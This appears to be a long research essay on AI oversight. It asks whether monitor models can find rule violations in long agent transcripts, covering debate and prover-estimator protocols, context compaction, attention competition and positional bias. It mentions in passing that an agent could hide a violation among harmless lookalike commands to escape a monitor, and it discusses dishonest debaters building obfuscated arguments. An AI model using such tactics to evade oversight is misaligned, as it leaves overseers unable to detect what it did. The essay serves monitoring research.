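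Optimists can reply that developers have hardly trained models to notice problems in long records that they haven't been told to look for, so current results underestimate what the models could learn. MRCR scores jumped between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in less than five months, so a severe weakness can shrink quickly. Fine-tuning also made Martin and Roger's model much better at spotting inserted actions, though not at spotting the harder violations. Developers also need models to grade long pieces of work for reinforcement learning, which is partly the same skill because the grader must notice errors that nobody has pointed out.

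But such a grader mainly learns whether the work succeeded, and an agent can succeed while breaking the user's rules. Developers would probably have to train separately for detecting broken rules, using long transcripts in which they know what the agent did wrong. Opus 4.7's lower MRCR score is another reason not to rely on general progress, since it shows that a long-context skill can decline from one model to the next. A company that moves its monitor to a newer model should therefore test it again on long transcripts before relying on it.

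## The case that overseers need not read everything

Supporters of debate question whether an overseer has to read long records. In a civil trial, lawyers for each side search a company's archive and show the judge the few documents on which the case depends, so the judge doesn't have to read the rest. If two AI models did the same with a transcript, the overseer could be a person, or a model that is reliable only on short texts.

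### One path through a tree of arguments

The theory comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which describes everything that anyone could say about a question as a tree. Each answer branches into objections, each objection into replies, and so on until the points are simple enough for the judge to decide. The full tree may be too large to read, but a debate follows only one path through it, because each debater gives its strongest reply and leaves out the rest. If both debaters argue well, the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, the best move in the board game Go depends on an enormous number of possible games, but a single game between strong players is evidence of which moves were good, and a novice can count the final score.

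*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a large change to a program could narrow to a single point. A reviewing model claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The model that wrote the code defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer then disputes one step, which uses code from an outside library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge then only has to check a version number and doesn't need to have read the rest of the code.

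Some questions come with more material than a judge could examine, such as a huge image or the whole internet. Irving and colleagues (2018) let the debaters reveal small parts of it. This works only if debaters cannot fake what they reveal, so Kenton and colleagues used a program to verify quotations in their debates. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier, and its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

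### Checking a million tokens by reading a thousand

Suppose the record of a company's purchasing agent has 1,024 sections of 1,000 tokens each. One model, the claimant, says the record contains 37 payments, and another, the challenger, disagrees. The judge would have to read just over a million tokens to count the payments.

Instead, the claimant splits the record in half and states how many payments each half contains. The judge checks that the two numbers add up to 37, and the challenger picks the half whose count it disputes. The claimant then does the same with that half. After ten splits, one section is left, and the judge reads it and counts the payments.

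Say the true number is 38, because section 700 contains two payments and the claimant counted one. The first three splits and the last might go like this:

| Split | Sections in dispute | Claimed counts | True counts | Challenger picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,024 | 20 + 17 = 37 | 20 + 18 = 38 | 513 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 513 to 1,024 | 9 + 8 = 17 | 10 + 8 = 18 | 513 to 768 |
| 3 | 513 to 768 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 641 to 768 |
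| 10 | 699 to 700 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 700 |

The claimant cannot get rid of the error along the way. The true total is 38, but the judge has checked that the claimant's counts for the two halves add up to 37, so at least one of those counts must be false. The same reasoning applies when the claimant splits that half. The claimant can choose where to put the error, but after ten splits it is in a section that the judge can count. If the total was right, an honest claimant gives the true count at every split, and the challenger loses whichever section it leads the judge to.

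The judge has read about a thousandth of the record and done ten additions. A record twice as long would need only one more split. Irving and colleagues use the same game to count the primes below an enormous number, and the judge ends up testing whether a single number is prime.

They also use complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, to describe the power of debate. A judge working alone can answer questions that take a manageable amount of work, meaning work that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one model presents answers, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a completed sudoku. Each further round of argument lets the judge settle more kinds of questions. If the number of rounds can grow with the question's length, debate covers PSPACE, the class of all problems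 a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes.

This result assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy and don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE. The result shows that the judge's limits need not hold debate back.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to inspect. One debater writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and the other names a step that it says is wrong. If each step combines two yes-or-no values, a calculation of *s* steps requires the judge to look at no more than

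log₂ *s* + 3

bits, or single yes-or-no values. For about a million steps, that means 20 bits to read which step is in dispute, one for its result and two for its inputs, or 23 in all. The debaters in this proof are again all-powerful, and a step in a formal calculation is far easier to judge than a passage in a transcript.

### Who does the long reading

The judge can read so little only because the challenger can locate the error. A challenger that guessed would have to pick the false half ten times in a row, so its chance of exposing the error would be 1 in 1,024, the same as if the judge had read one section at random.

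Even a challenger that knew the total was wrong, perhaps from a bank statement, would have to read at least 512 sections and as many as 1,023 to find the error. It could count the payments in one half of the sections and compare its count with the claimant's. If the counts matched, the error would be in the other half, and it would have to count half of that, and so on.

Debate therefore moves the long reading from the judge to the debaters, which are also language models and can suffer from context rot. If the challenger overlooks the same payment as the claimant, it accepts the total and the judge never sees section 700. This is a particular risk when both debaters are copies of one model.

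The debaters have some advantages over a monitor that reads a transcript once. They can go through the sections one at a time or use a search program, and training rewards the challenger for every error it exposes. The judge can also reject a mistaken objection quickly, by reading only one section. But Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

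Payments are a convenient example because, unlike many violations, they add up. In the earlier example of the test database, each part of the transcript looked harmless, so no half would have stood out. A debater could still quote the user's instruction, the edit and the deletion side by side, and the judge would see the violation in less than a page of text. Its opponent could quote any passage in which the user gave permission. But one of the debaters would first have to connect the three events.

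Factored cognition instead divides the reading among many workers, who can be people or models. It splits a task into pieces small enough for each worker to complete one without seeing the others, then combines their results. To check the payments, 1,024 workers would count one section each and others would add up the counts. No worker needs to read more than 1,000 tokens or know where an error is. However, the workers together still read the whole record, and they may all miss a violation spread over several pieces.

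Amplification, a training method that Irving and colleagues compare with debate, also relies on dividing questions into parts. A person answers a hard question with help from AI assistants that each take a part of it, and developers train a model to imitate the combined answer. A debate examines only the disputed part of the question.

### Limiting the debaters' work

If the theory assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, it doesn't show that honesty is practical, because an honest debater might need years to refute a lie that took seconds to invent. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates in which the honest side does only somewhat more work than it would take to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

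Their example is a long legal contract written by a model. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage matters, but having experts read whole contracts to train the model would be too expensive. In a doubly-efficient debate, one model writes out its full reasoning, the other names a step it considers wrong, and a person judges that step. The person sees a few sentences, however long the contract is.

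The next table gives the bounds for three versions of the method, leaving out constant factors. *T* is the number of steps in the reasoning, *S* is the memory it needs, and *l* is the length of a question to a human judge.

| Version | Judge's work | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated splitting, as with the payments | *S* × log *T* | Fixed number |
| Full written reasoning, one disputed step | *l* × log *T* | Fixed number |
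| The same, when people may disagree | *K*² + *l* × log *T* | Proportional to *K*² |

The judge's work stays small because log₂ *T* grows slowly. Increasing *T* from a million steps to a billion raises log₂ *T* only from about 20 to about 30.

*K* measures how strongly the result depends on individual judgements. If the share of people who would say "yes" to each question changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result changes by less than *K* points. Suppose a model reviews research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out one study because it considers it flawed. It has to state what share of people would agree, say 75 per cent. If its opponent disputes this step, human raters examine the study, and the model wins if roughly three quarters of them find the flaw.

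*K* can be as large as *T*, and the method saves human effort only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*. Even with *K* = 1, following the published protocol exactly would take more than 8 million human judgements to settle one dispute, presumably because it uses constants that suit the proof. The theorem establishes that this number does not grow with the length of the reasoning.

The main practical limit is that the first model must write out an argument so complete that a person could have checked all of it. An agent's transcript records each action but doesn't explain why it was acceptable. The plan for models in everyday use also relies heavily on the second model. People judge disputed steps only during training. After that, the system accepts the first model's answer unless the second model objects, so nobody would catch a flaw the second model missed.

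### The obfuscated arguments objection

Writing out every step takes a lot of work, so researchers had hoped that debaters could go straight to the disputed point. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano explained why this can fail. They tested debate with human debaters and judges, partly on physics problems, and found that a dishonest debater could often construct a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

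They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, so it must have smaller factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X* either. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater that could always tell which one could find the factors by repeatedly splitting the range. Encryption relies on how hard it is to factor such numbers. This is the payments game with sections that nobody can count, so the challenger knows the total is wrong but not which half to pick.

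Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because a search for factors looks very different from a proof that the test works. The physics arguments were harder to recognise. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the claim supports its answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, it is either defending something true or has gathered enough false assumptions to support a false answer.

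Honest arguments can be just as long, with a conclusion that depends on every step. If a dishonest argument has 100 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks a step at random will find it correct 99 times out of 100, compared with every time for an honest argument. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding the error, the judge would have to check 95 steps. In the physics debates, favouring the honest side often required a judge to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single step, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

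They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would expose its flaws. The argument must be either short enough to check or so robust that only many errors together could make it wrong.

The problem is milder when the debaters disagree about what a record contains, because a challenger that reads section 700 carefully will see the second payment. But it is more serious when they disagree about what the contents imply as a whole, such as whether 1,000 changes to a program have together created a security hole. A challenger might have good reason to suspect a hole and still be unable to point to it.

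### Winning without finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets an honest debater win without finding the flaw. One model, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose estimate it thinks is too high or too low and divides it further. At the last level, a human judge decides. In each round, the prover gains points only if it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error, and it gains more for a larger error.

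Suppose the prover hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither model knows which it is. The estimator gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same at the next level, the estimate will be off by about one point. The prover gains very little from arguing this way, so training should discourage it.

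The estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average without using much more computation than the prover. An honest prover can win only if it can answer all the subclaims correctly and its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, for some small number ρ.

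Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If a random quarter were wrong, each favourable study would have a 25 per cent chance of being wrong and the conclusion would certainly fail, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. A claim that holds only if all its subclaims are true is much less stable. If a random one of 100 subclaims is wrong, each has only a 1 per cent chance of being wrong but the conclusion still fails, so ρ is 100.

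A low ρ makes training practical. With *d* levels of division, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ^*d*, compared with *q*^*d* if the estimator picked one of *q* subclaims at random each time. The two rates are the same in the payments example, because a total is right only if both halves are right, which makes ρ and *q* both 2. Ten levels give a factor of 1,024 either way.

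The number of subclaims per round, *q*, must also stay small, because the bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2^(3*q*), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee holds on average over many debates, so the verdict in any one debate may be wrong. The first version defined stability incorrectly, so a July 2026 revision corrected the theorem. The paper leaves experiments with language models for future work.

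A similar condition applies when there is no opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that developers can count on having two equally capable debaters, one of them truthful. They show that a judge can check a single model's work by testing a sample of its answers, provided that a small share of wrong answers would not change the result. If 1 per cent of the answers were wrong, 300 random checks would find at least one error about 95 per cent of the time, however long the work was. But 300 checks would almost never find a single wrong answer among a million. An earlier theorem that Chen and colleagues cite rules out an efficient method that works in every case, because a result may depend on all the answers being right.

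Prover-estimator debate and spot checks both work best for conclusions that rest on plenty of overlapping evidence, such as "this program passes its tests" or "most of this report is accurate". A monitor's verdict that a transcript contains no violations is different, because one forbidden action among 1,000 makes it false. Prover-estimator debate would still discourage false verdicts of this kind but would have trouble rewarding true ones. The theory therefore supports partial reading more strongly for judging the general quality of long work than for ruling out a single violation.

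### Agents that keep their contexts short

There is also experimental evidence that models can handle long material without having it all in view. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, published in November, compared three ways of managing an agent's context:

- With full history, the agent keeps every action and result in its context until the task is done.
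- With threshold compaction, it replaces its context with a summary at a set length.
- With single-action compaction, it updates a short description of the situation after every action and discards everything else.

The experiments used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 13 benchmarks. Six had tasks with many steps, such as fixing software or answering questions from several Wikipedia articles. The other seven had long inputs, which the short-context agents received as files. An agent could search a file for a word and read a few thousand characters around each match, so most of the text never entered its context. The next table shows accuracy on six of the 13 benchmarks, first with the full history or document in context and then with a limit of 16,000 tokens.

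| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, full | Opus 4.5, short | GPT-5.6 Sol, full | GPT-5.6 Sol, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 70.0% | 68.8% | 84.4% | 84.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 47.2% | 48.3% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| FRAMES (Wikipedia questions) | 81.0% | 79.6% | 90.2% | 87.1% |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 68.0% | 67.6% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| AA-LCR (sets of documents) | 65.0% | 84.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% |
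| BABILong (facts scattered in books) | 67.1% | 92.0% | 70.7% | 94.0% |

Short contexts reduced the agents' performance only slightly on tasks with many steps and often improved it on long inputs. Some of the gains are hard to interpret because BABILong includes texts of up to a million tokens, which exceed Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window. AA-LCR is a fairer comparison because its document sets fit within that window, and Opus 4.5 still gained 19 points by reading selectively.

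Single-action compaction also worked surprisingly well. Half of the tasks never needed more than 7,000 to 9,000 tokens of context, depending on the model and benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 scored 70.2 per cent, about the same as with its full history, and compaction lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by two points.

Smaller open-weight models handled context limits less well. All five that Belcak and colleagues tested scored lower on SWE-bench Verified with a 16,000-token limit than with their full history. Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0 to 3.6 per cent, mostly because it wrote so much that it had little room to make progress between summaries.

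The cost savings are partly hypothetical. Belcak and colleagues found that on three open-weight models, generating a token with a 256,000-token window cost 3.6 to 7 times as much as with a 16,000-token window. They estimated that if the providers of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed on similar savings, compaction would make the tasks with many steps 2.2 to 8.8 times cheaper. At list prices, running SWE-bench Verified with the 16,000-token limit lowered the bill for Opus 4.5 from $420 to $313 but raised it for GPT-5.6 Sol from $168 to $203. Selective reading lowered both bills on AA-LCR, from $52 to $26.50 and from $37.60 to $11.60.

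All these results measure agents doing tasks, not overseers looking for faults. In one AA-LCR question, the agent had to rank industries by their breaches of consumer law, so it searched the documents for words such as "infringement" and read the lines around them. A monitor can search for a known danger in the same way, but it may not know which words a violation would contain.

An agent's summaries also serve a different purpose. Belcak and colleagues found that the best ones gave the task, the plan and the facts needed for the next steps, and did not narrate what the agent had done. A monitor needs that history. It could search a complete copy of the record, as Belcak and colleagues suggest for agents that need a lost detail, but it would first have to suspect something. A failed test may prompt an agent to go back for a fact it overlooked, but a monitor gets no such warning if it never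 opens the passage with the violation.

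## Is length itself the cause, or competing content?

The agents that Belcak and colleagues tested often did better on long documents when they read only a small part of them. They may have gained from the shorter inputs, or from skipping passages that would have misled them. How an operator should prepare a monitor's input depends on which it was. If length itself does the damage, the operator has to shorten the input, even by cutting text that nobody could confuse with a violation. If competing content is the cause, the operator can leave harmless filler in and should instead remove or label passages that look like the evidence but aren't.

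### How a model divides its attention

To divide its attention, a model scores each token in view for relevance, and the softmax formula turns these scores into shares that add up to one. If the evidence scores *s* and the other tokens score *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, the evidence receives a share of

e^*s* / (e^*s* + e^*t*₁ + e^*t*₂ + …)

where e is about 2.718. Suppose the evidence is a single token with a score of 10, and every filler token scores 0. Since e^10 is about 22,026 and e^0 is 1, the evidence gets 22,026 / 23,026 of the attention among 1,000 filler tokens, or 0.96. Among 32,000 filler tokens it gets 0.41. Rivals take up far less space. A token that scores 9.5 draws as much attention as 13,360 filler tokens, and three such tokens cut the share to 0.35 by themselves.

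In the formula, the effect of length depends on how low the filler scores, so the formula doesn't settle whether length itself is the cause. If the filler scored −5 instead of 0, the evidence would get 0.99 of the attention even with 32,000 filler tokens. A real model also computes many such shares in parallel, so no single one determines its answer.

Length can also do harm indirectly, because a longer text is more likely to contain a passage that competes strongly with the evidence. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on accuracy from this idea. If each added passage has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring high enough to draw the model away from the evidence, the chance that none does is 90 per cent among 1,000 passages, 37 per cent among 10,000 and 4 per cent among 32,000. The theorem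 assumes that the scores are independent, which is unlikely in real text. It counts only the passages that could compete with the evidence, and these may be a small part of the input.

### Losses with nothing to compete

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule out every cause except length. They took short problems and put filler between the information and the question. In separate runs, they asked the models to recite the problem word for word, to check that the models could still find it. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, as many as without filler, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2 per cent.

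The filler in this test was essays, which might have distracted the models. Du and colleagues therefore replaced the essays with blank spaces, and finally hid the filler from attention altogether. With the filler hidden, the models attended to the same text as in the short version. The only difference was that the position numbers models use to track word order still included the hidden tokens. The next table shows accuracy with no filler and with 30,000 hidden tokens.

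| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, hidden filler | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, hidden filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

The model cannot attend to hidden tokens, so competition for attention cannot explain these losses. Distance between the information and the question doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy either. When Du and colleagues put the information and the question side by side after 30,000 blank spaces, accuracy still fell by up to 20 per cent for Llama and 17 per cent for Mistral.

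Blank spaces hurt larger models less. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 solved every addition problem at every length. On school mathematics, GPT-4o lost 7 to 8.5 points while Gemini gained 6 to 9. Claude's results are hard to use because the published figures for addition and coding are identical at every length, which suggests a copying error.

Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant information, then solves the problem in a new, short prompt that contains only the copy. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on the question-answering tasks in RULER. A monitor could copy out suspicious passages before judging them, but it would not judge any passage it had overlooked when copying.

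### Text that resembles the evidence

Most long inputs contain text that resembles the evidence more than essays or blank spaces do. In one test, Chroma asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. It then added up to four distractors, such as advice from a professor or the classmate's worst advice. A single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Some distractors lowered it more than others, and these differences grew as the input got longer.

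Chroma also wrote eight versions of the evidence for each question, some worded much more like the question than others. In short inputs, the better models could find even the least similar versions. They failed only when Chroma added more text, so the wording alone did not cause the failures.

In another experiment, Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. Across all 18 models, performance was better with the shuffled text than with the original, although the length and the sentences were the same. Something other than length must account for this difference, but Chroma offers no firm explanation.

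*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) introduced a needle test in which models cannot rely on words shared between the question and the relevant text. One question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the only clue in the text is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To answer, a model has to use the fact that the museum is in Helsinki and connect it to the question.

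Small models do badly on this test as inputs grow. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's score fell by more than half, from 36.7 per cent at 4,000 tokens to 17.2 per cent at 32,000. On a more ordinary question-answering task, its score fell by only about a tenth over the same range, from 86.4 to 77.0 per cent.

The softmax formula may explain this. Evidence that shares no words with the question probably gets a lower score. If it scores 6 instead of 10, its share of attention is 0.29 among 1,000 filler tokens and 0.01 among 32,000, so filler can take most of the attention even when each filler token scores low.

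*UNREAL* (2026) compared random passages with passages that a search had picked as relevant to the question. The right passage was always present, but the search results did more harm than the same number of random passages, and the gap widened as the number of passages grew.

### Holding length fixed

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, set out to separate the two causes. Each text contains a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends by asking for the river's code. Liu gave five small open models four versions of each text:

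- The short version contains only the statement and the question.
- The neutral version adds random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence.
- The competing version adds statements of the same form, each giving the secret code of one of 51 things.
- The masked version adds filler but hides it from attention, as Du and colleagues did.

The last three versions are equally long and have the statement in the same place, so only the surrounding text differs.

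Neutral filler barely reduced accuracy, which stayed at 97 to 100 per cent on four of the five models. This held up to 4,000 tokens for all four, and up to 32,000 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. With competing statements, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored only 11 to 21 per cent between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens.

Some of this loss was unavoidable. The list of 51 things includes the river, so some of the competing statements give the river a different code. Nothing in the text shows which code is right, so even a perfect reader would have to guess, and would be right half the time with one rival code and a quarter of the time with three. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens with at least one rival code, the models scored 25 to 52 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Without a rival code they scored 97 to 100 per cent, although statements of the same form surrounded the evidence. The experiment therefore shows that contradictions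 lower accuracy, but not that every similar-looking statement does. Its result for neutral filler is more informative, because the model could always have found the answer in those texts.

Liu also measured the share of attention that the evidence received in the eight attention heads that focused on it most in the short version. (Heads are parallel units in a model, and each computes its own shares of attention.) Over 126,473 trials, this share explained 35 to 58 per cent of the variation in how much probability the models lost on the right answer, while length explained 2 to 8 per cent. Most of these texts had between 512 and 2,048 tokens, a range in which length was unlikely to show much effect. But attention also predicted the loss far better than length did in the two models that Liu analysed between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens.

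On Qwen2.5-1.5B, performance barely changed until the evidence's share of attention fell to about 0.35, then it dropped steeply. A model can lose about half of the attention it would give the evidence in a short text and still answer correctly, then fail when slightly more content competes for that attention. Liu did not change the attention directly, so low attention to the evidence predicts failure but may not cause it.

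### The dispute over hidden filler

Liu's masked version challenges the main experiment of Du and colleagues. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code in 96 to 99 per cent of cases when the neutral filler was visible, but in only 48 to 54 per cent when it was hidden. Visible filler should do at least as much harm as hidden filler. Liu attributes the loss to the jump in position numbers created by hiding the filler, which does not occur in training. If so, hiding the filler introduces a new problem instead of isolating the effect of length.

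The losses are real, but their interpretation is disputed. Liu repeated the experiment on multiple-choice questions with two other models, which lost 11 to 18 points with 30,000 hidden tokens.

It is also unclear whether length harms reasoning as little as it harms finding a code. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1 per cent without filler and 57.5 per cent with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text. It scored only 36.0 per cent with blank spaces of the same length, although blank spaces seem to add hardly any competing content. Liu did not test longer neutral text on these questions and accepts that length may harm reasoning.

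The first experiment by Du and colleagues is better evidence on this point, because the models could see the essays and no position numbers were missing. On the addition task, Llama's accuracy fell by 59 per cent from a baseline of 96 per cent within 7,000 tokens, while its ability to recite the numbers fell by only 8 per cent. Essays contain little that a model could mistake for a list of numbers to add. A monitor might likewise find every relevant action and still fail to work out what the actions mean together.

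All of Liu's evidence on competition comes from one artificial task and models with at most 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Leading models are much larger and may handle both filler and contradictions better.

### Shortening and cleaning

Other experiments suggest that both remedies work, but under different conditions. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, gave models a question, a passage with the answer, and enough other passages to fill 128,000 tokens. They gradually replaced easy filler with hard distractors, which were Wikipedia passages on the right topic that didn't contain the answer. The first 10 per cent of hard distractors caused a disproportionate share of the total drop in performance, including 58 per cent of it in one test with Qwen2.5-7B.

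Gao and colleagues explain this with the softmax formula. In Llama-3.1-8B, hard distractors scored on average 5.83 higher than easy ones, so each hard token received about 340 (e^5.83) times as much attention as an easy one. When a tenth of the filler is hard, that tenth receives about 97 per cent of the attention that goes to filler.

They then tested removing passages from inputs of about 131,000 tokens, taking out hard distractors in one version and random passages in the other. Accuracy rose almost equally in both until 47,000 tokens were left, so the gains came mainly from the shorter input. Removing hard distractors was clearly better only at 27,000 tokens, when they made up just 3 per cent of the filler. Removing only some of the hard distractors may therefore help little more than cutting the same amount of text at random, provided the random cut spares the evidence.

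Even a short stretch of irrelevant text can make the right answer less likely. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) put 1 to 300 tokens of such text in front of a question and found that the effect stopped growing at about 50 tokens.

In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026), the small model Phi-2 gave exactly the right answer 52.5 per cent of the time when it saw only the right passage, and 24.5 per cent when 19 strongly competing passages were added. Replacing 15 of the competing passages with less relevant ones, while keeping the number and length of passages fixed, raised this to 30.5 per cent, recovering 6 of the 28 percentage points lost. The remaining loss could come from the extra text, the four strongly competing passages still present, or both.

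Newer models seem less sensitive to irrelevant text. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested four of them on BABILong, where relevant facts are scattered through the text, using texts of up to 32,000 tokens. It cut each text to a quarter of its length, either by removing only irrelevant sentences or by removing the middle regardless of content.

| Model | Full text | Irrelevant text removed | Middle removed |
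|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 27.9% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 42.9% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5% | 73.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 95.0% | 30.8% |

Removing irrelevant text helped the two weaker models by 8 to 10 points and made almost no difference to the stronger two. Removing the middle hurt all four, because it nearly always deleted some of the facts. An operator with a strong monitor may therefore gain little from cutting transcripts of this length, and may lose a lot by cutting the wrong part. Arjmandi could tell which sentences mattered because the facts follow a fixed pattern, but violations in agent transcripts don't. The results also provide little evidence about transcripts of 500,000 tokens.

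### Repetition in transcripts

None of these experiments used agents' transcripts, so applying their results to monitoring is an inference. But transcripts contain a lot of competing content. An agent may run the same test 40 times with nearly identical output, or edit a setting repeatedly and leave every old value in the record. In the earlier database example, the name "test" refers to one database until action 400 and to another afterwards. A monitor that relies on the old meaning will classify the deletion as harmless.

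Unlike the secret codes, a transcript usually shows which value is current, because the latest edit replaces the earlier ones. Models can still get this wrong. Liu cites earlier experiments in which models had to give the latest of several values, and their accuracy fell towards zero as updates accumulated.

Length will probably also reduce a monitor's performance more than it reduced that of Liu's models. Liu's question repeats the wording of the evidence, so the evidence should score very high. Violations seldom share words with a monitor's instructions, so monitoring is closer to the Helsinki question, where the evidence is weak and ordinary filler is enough to hide it.

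Martin and Roger padded transcripts with harmless coding sessions, which added both length and commands similar to the violations, so either could explain their results. A better test would pad the same violations with equal amounts of ordinary prose, unrelated commands, or commands that closely resemble the violations. If monitors missed equally many violations in all three conditions, length would be the likelier cause.

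Operators can reduce some of the competing content without losing information. Software could replace exact repeats of an output with one copy and a count, and label old settings as replaced. It should not delete outputs that are only similar, because the violation may be the one command among 40 similar ones that sends data to a different server.

An agent could also try to hide a violation by surrounding it with harmless lookalikes. In the softmax example, three lookalikes draw as much attention as 40,000 tokens of filler, so an operator who watched only for unusually long transcripts would not notice them.

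## How much does the position of evidence matter?

A model may find an answer in one input but miss it in another that contains the same text in a different order. Researchers call this positional bias. Martin and Roger found that monitors did worst on violations near the middle of a transcript. Judges show another form of this bias when they favour a side because of when it speaks or where its answer appears in the prompt.

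### The U-shaped curve

Most research on the subject goes back to *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave a model 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. One passage contained the answer, and the others were the closest search matches that did not. The researchers then changed only the position of the passage with the answer.

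The next table shows accuracy with 20 passages (about 3,000 tokens), by the position of the passage that contains the answer. The last column shows accuracy when the model answered from memory, without any passages.

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 56.1% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
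| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 48.3% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 31.5% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo was most accurate when the answer was near the start or end of the context and least accurate when it was in the middle. With the answer in the tenth passage, it did slightly worse than with no passages. The other models showed this pattern less strongly. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct lost only about four percentage points between their best and worst positions, and LongChat-13B's accuracy hardly recovered when the answer was at the end.

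In another test, the models had to look up a random code in a list of up to 300 pairs. The version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a longer window scored 45.6 per cent at its worst position. It scored 100 per cent with 300 pairs when the request came both before and after the list. These models process text in order, so a request that comes only at the end can't affect how they process the list. The same change barely helped with the Wikipedia passages, where recognising the answer takes more than matching a code. Martin and Roger's monitors also had instructions on both sides of the transcript and still missed violations.

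### When the beginning loses its advantage

Later studies disagreed about whether models perform worst when the evidence is in the middle of the input, and some that used inputs of about 100,000 tokens found no drop there. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suspected that the effect of position depends on how much of the context window the input fills. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, placing a short puzzle at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text.

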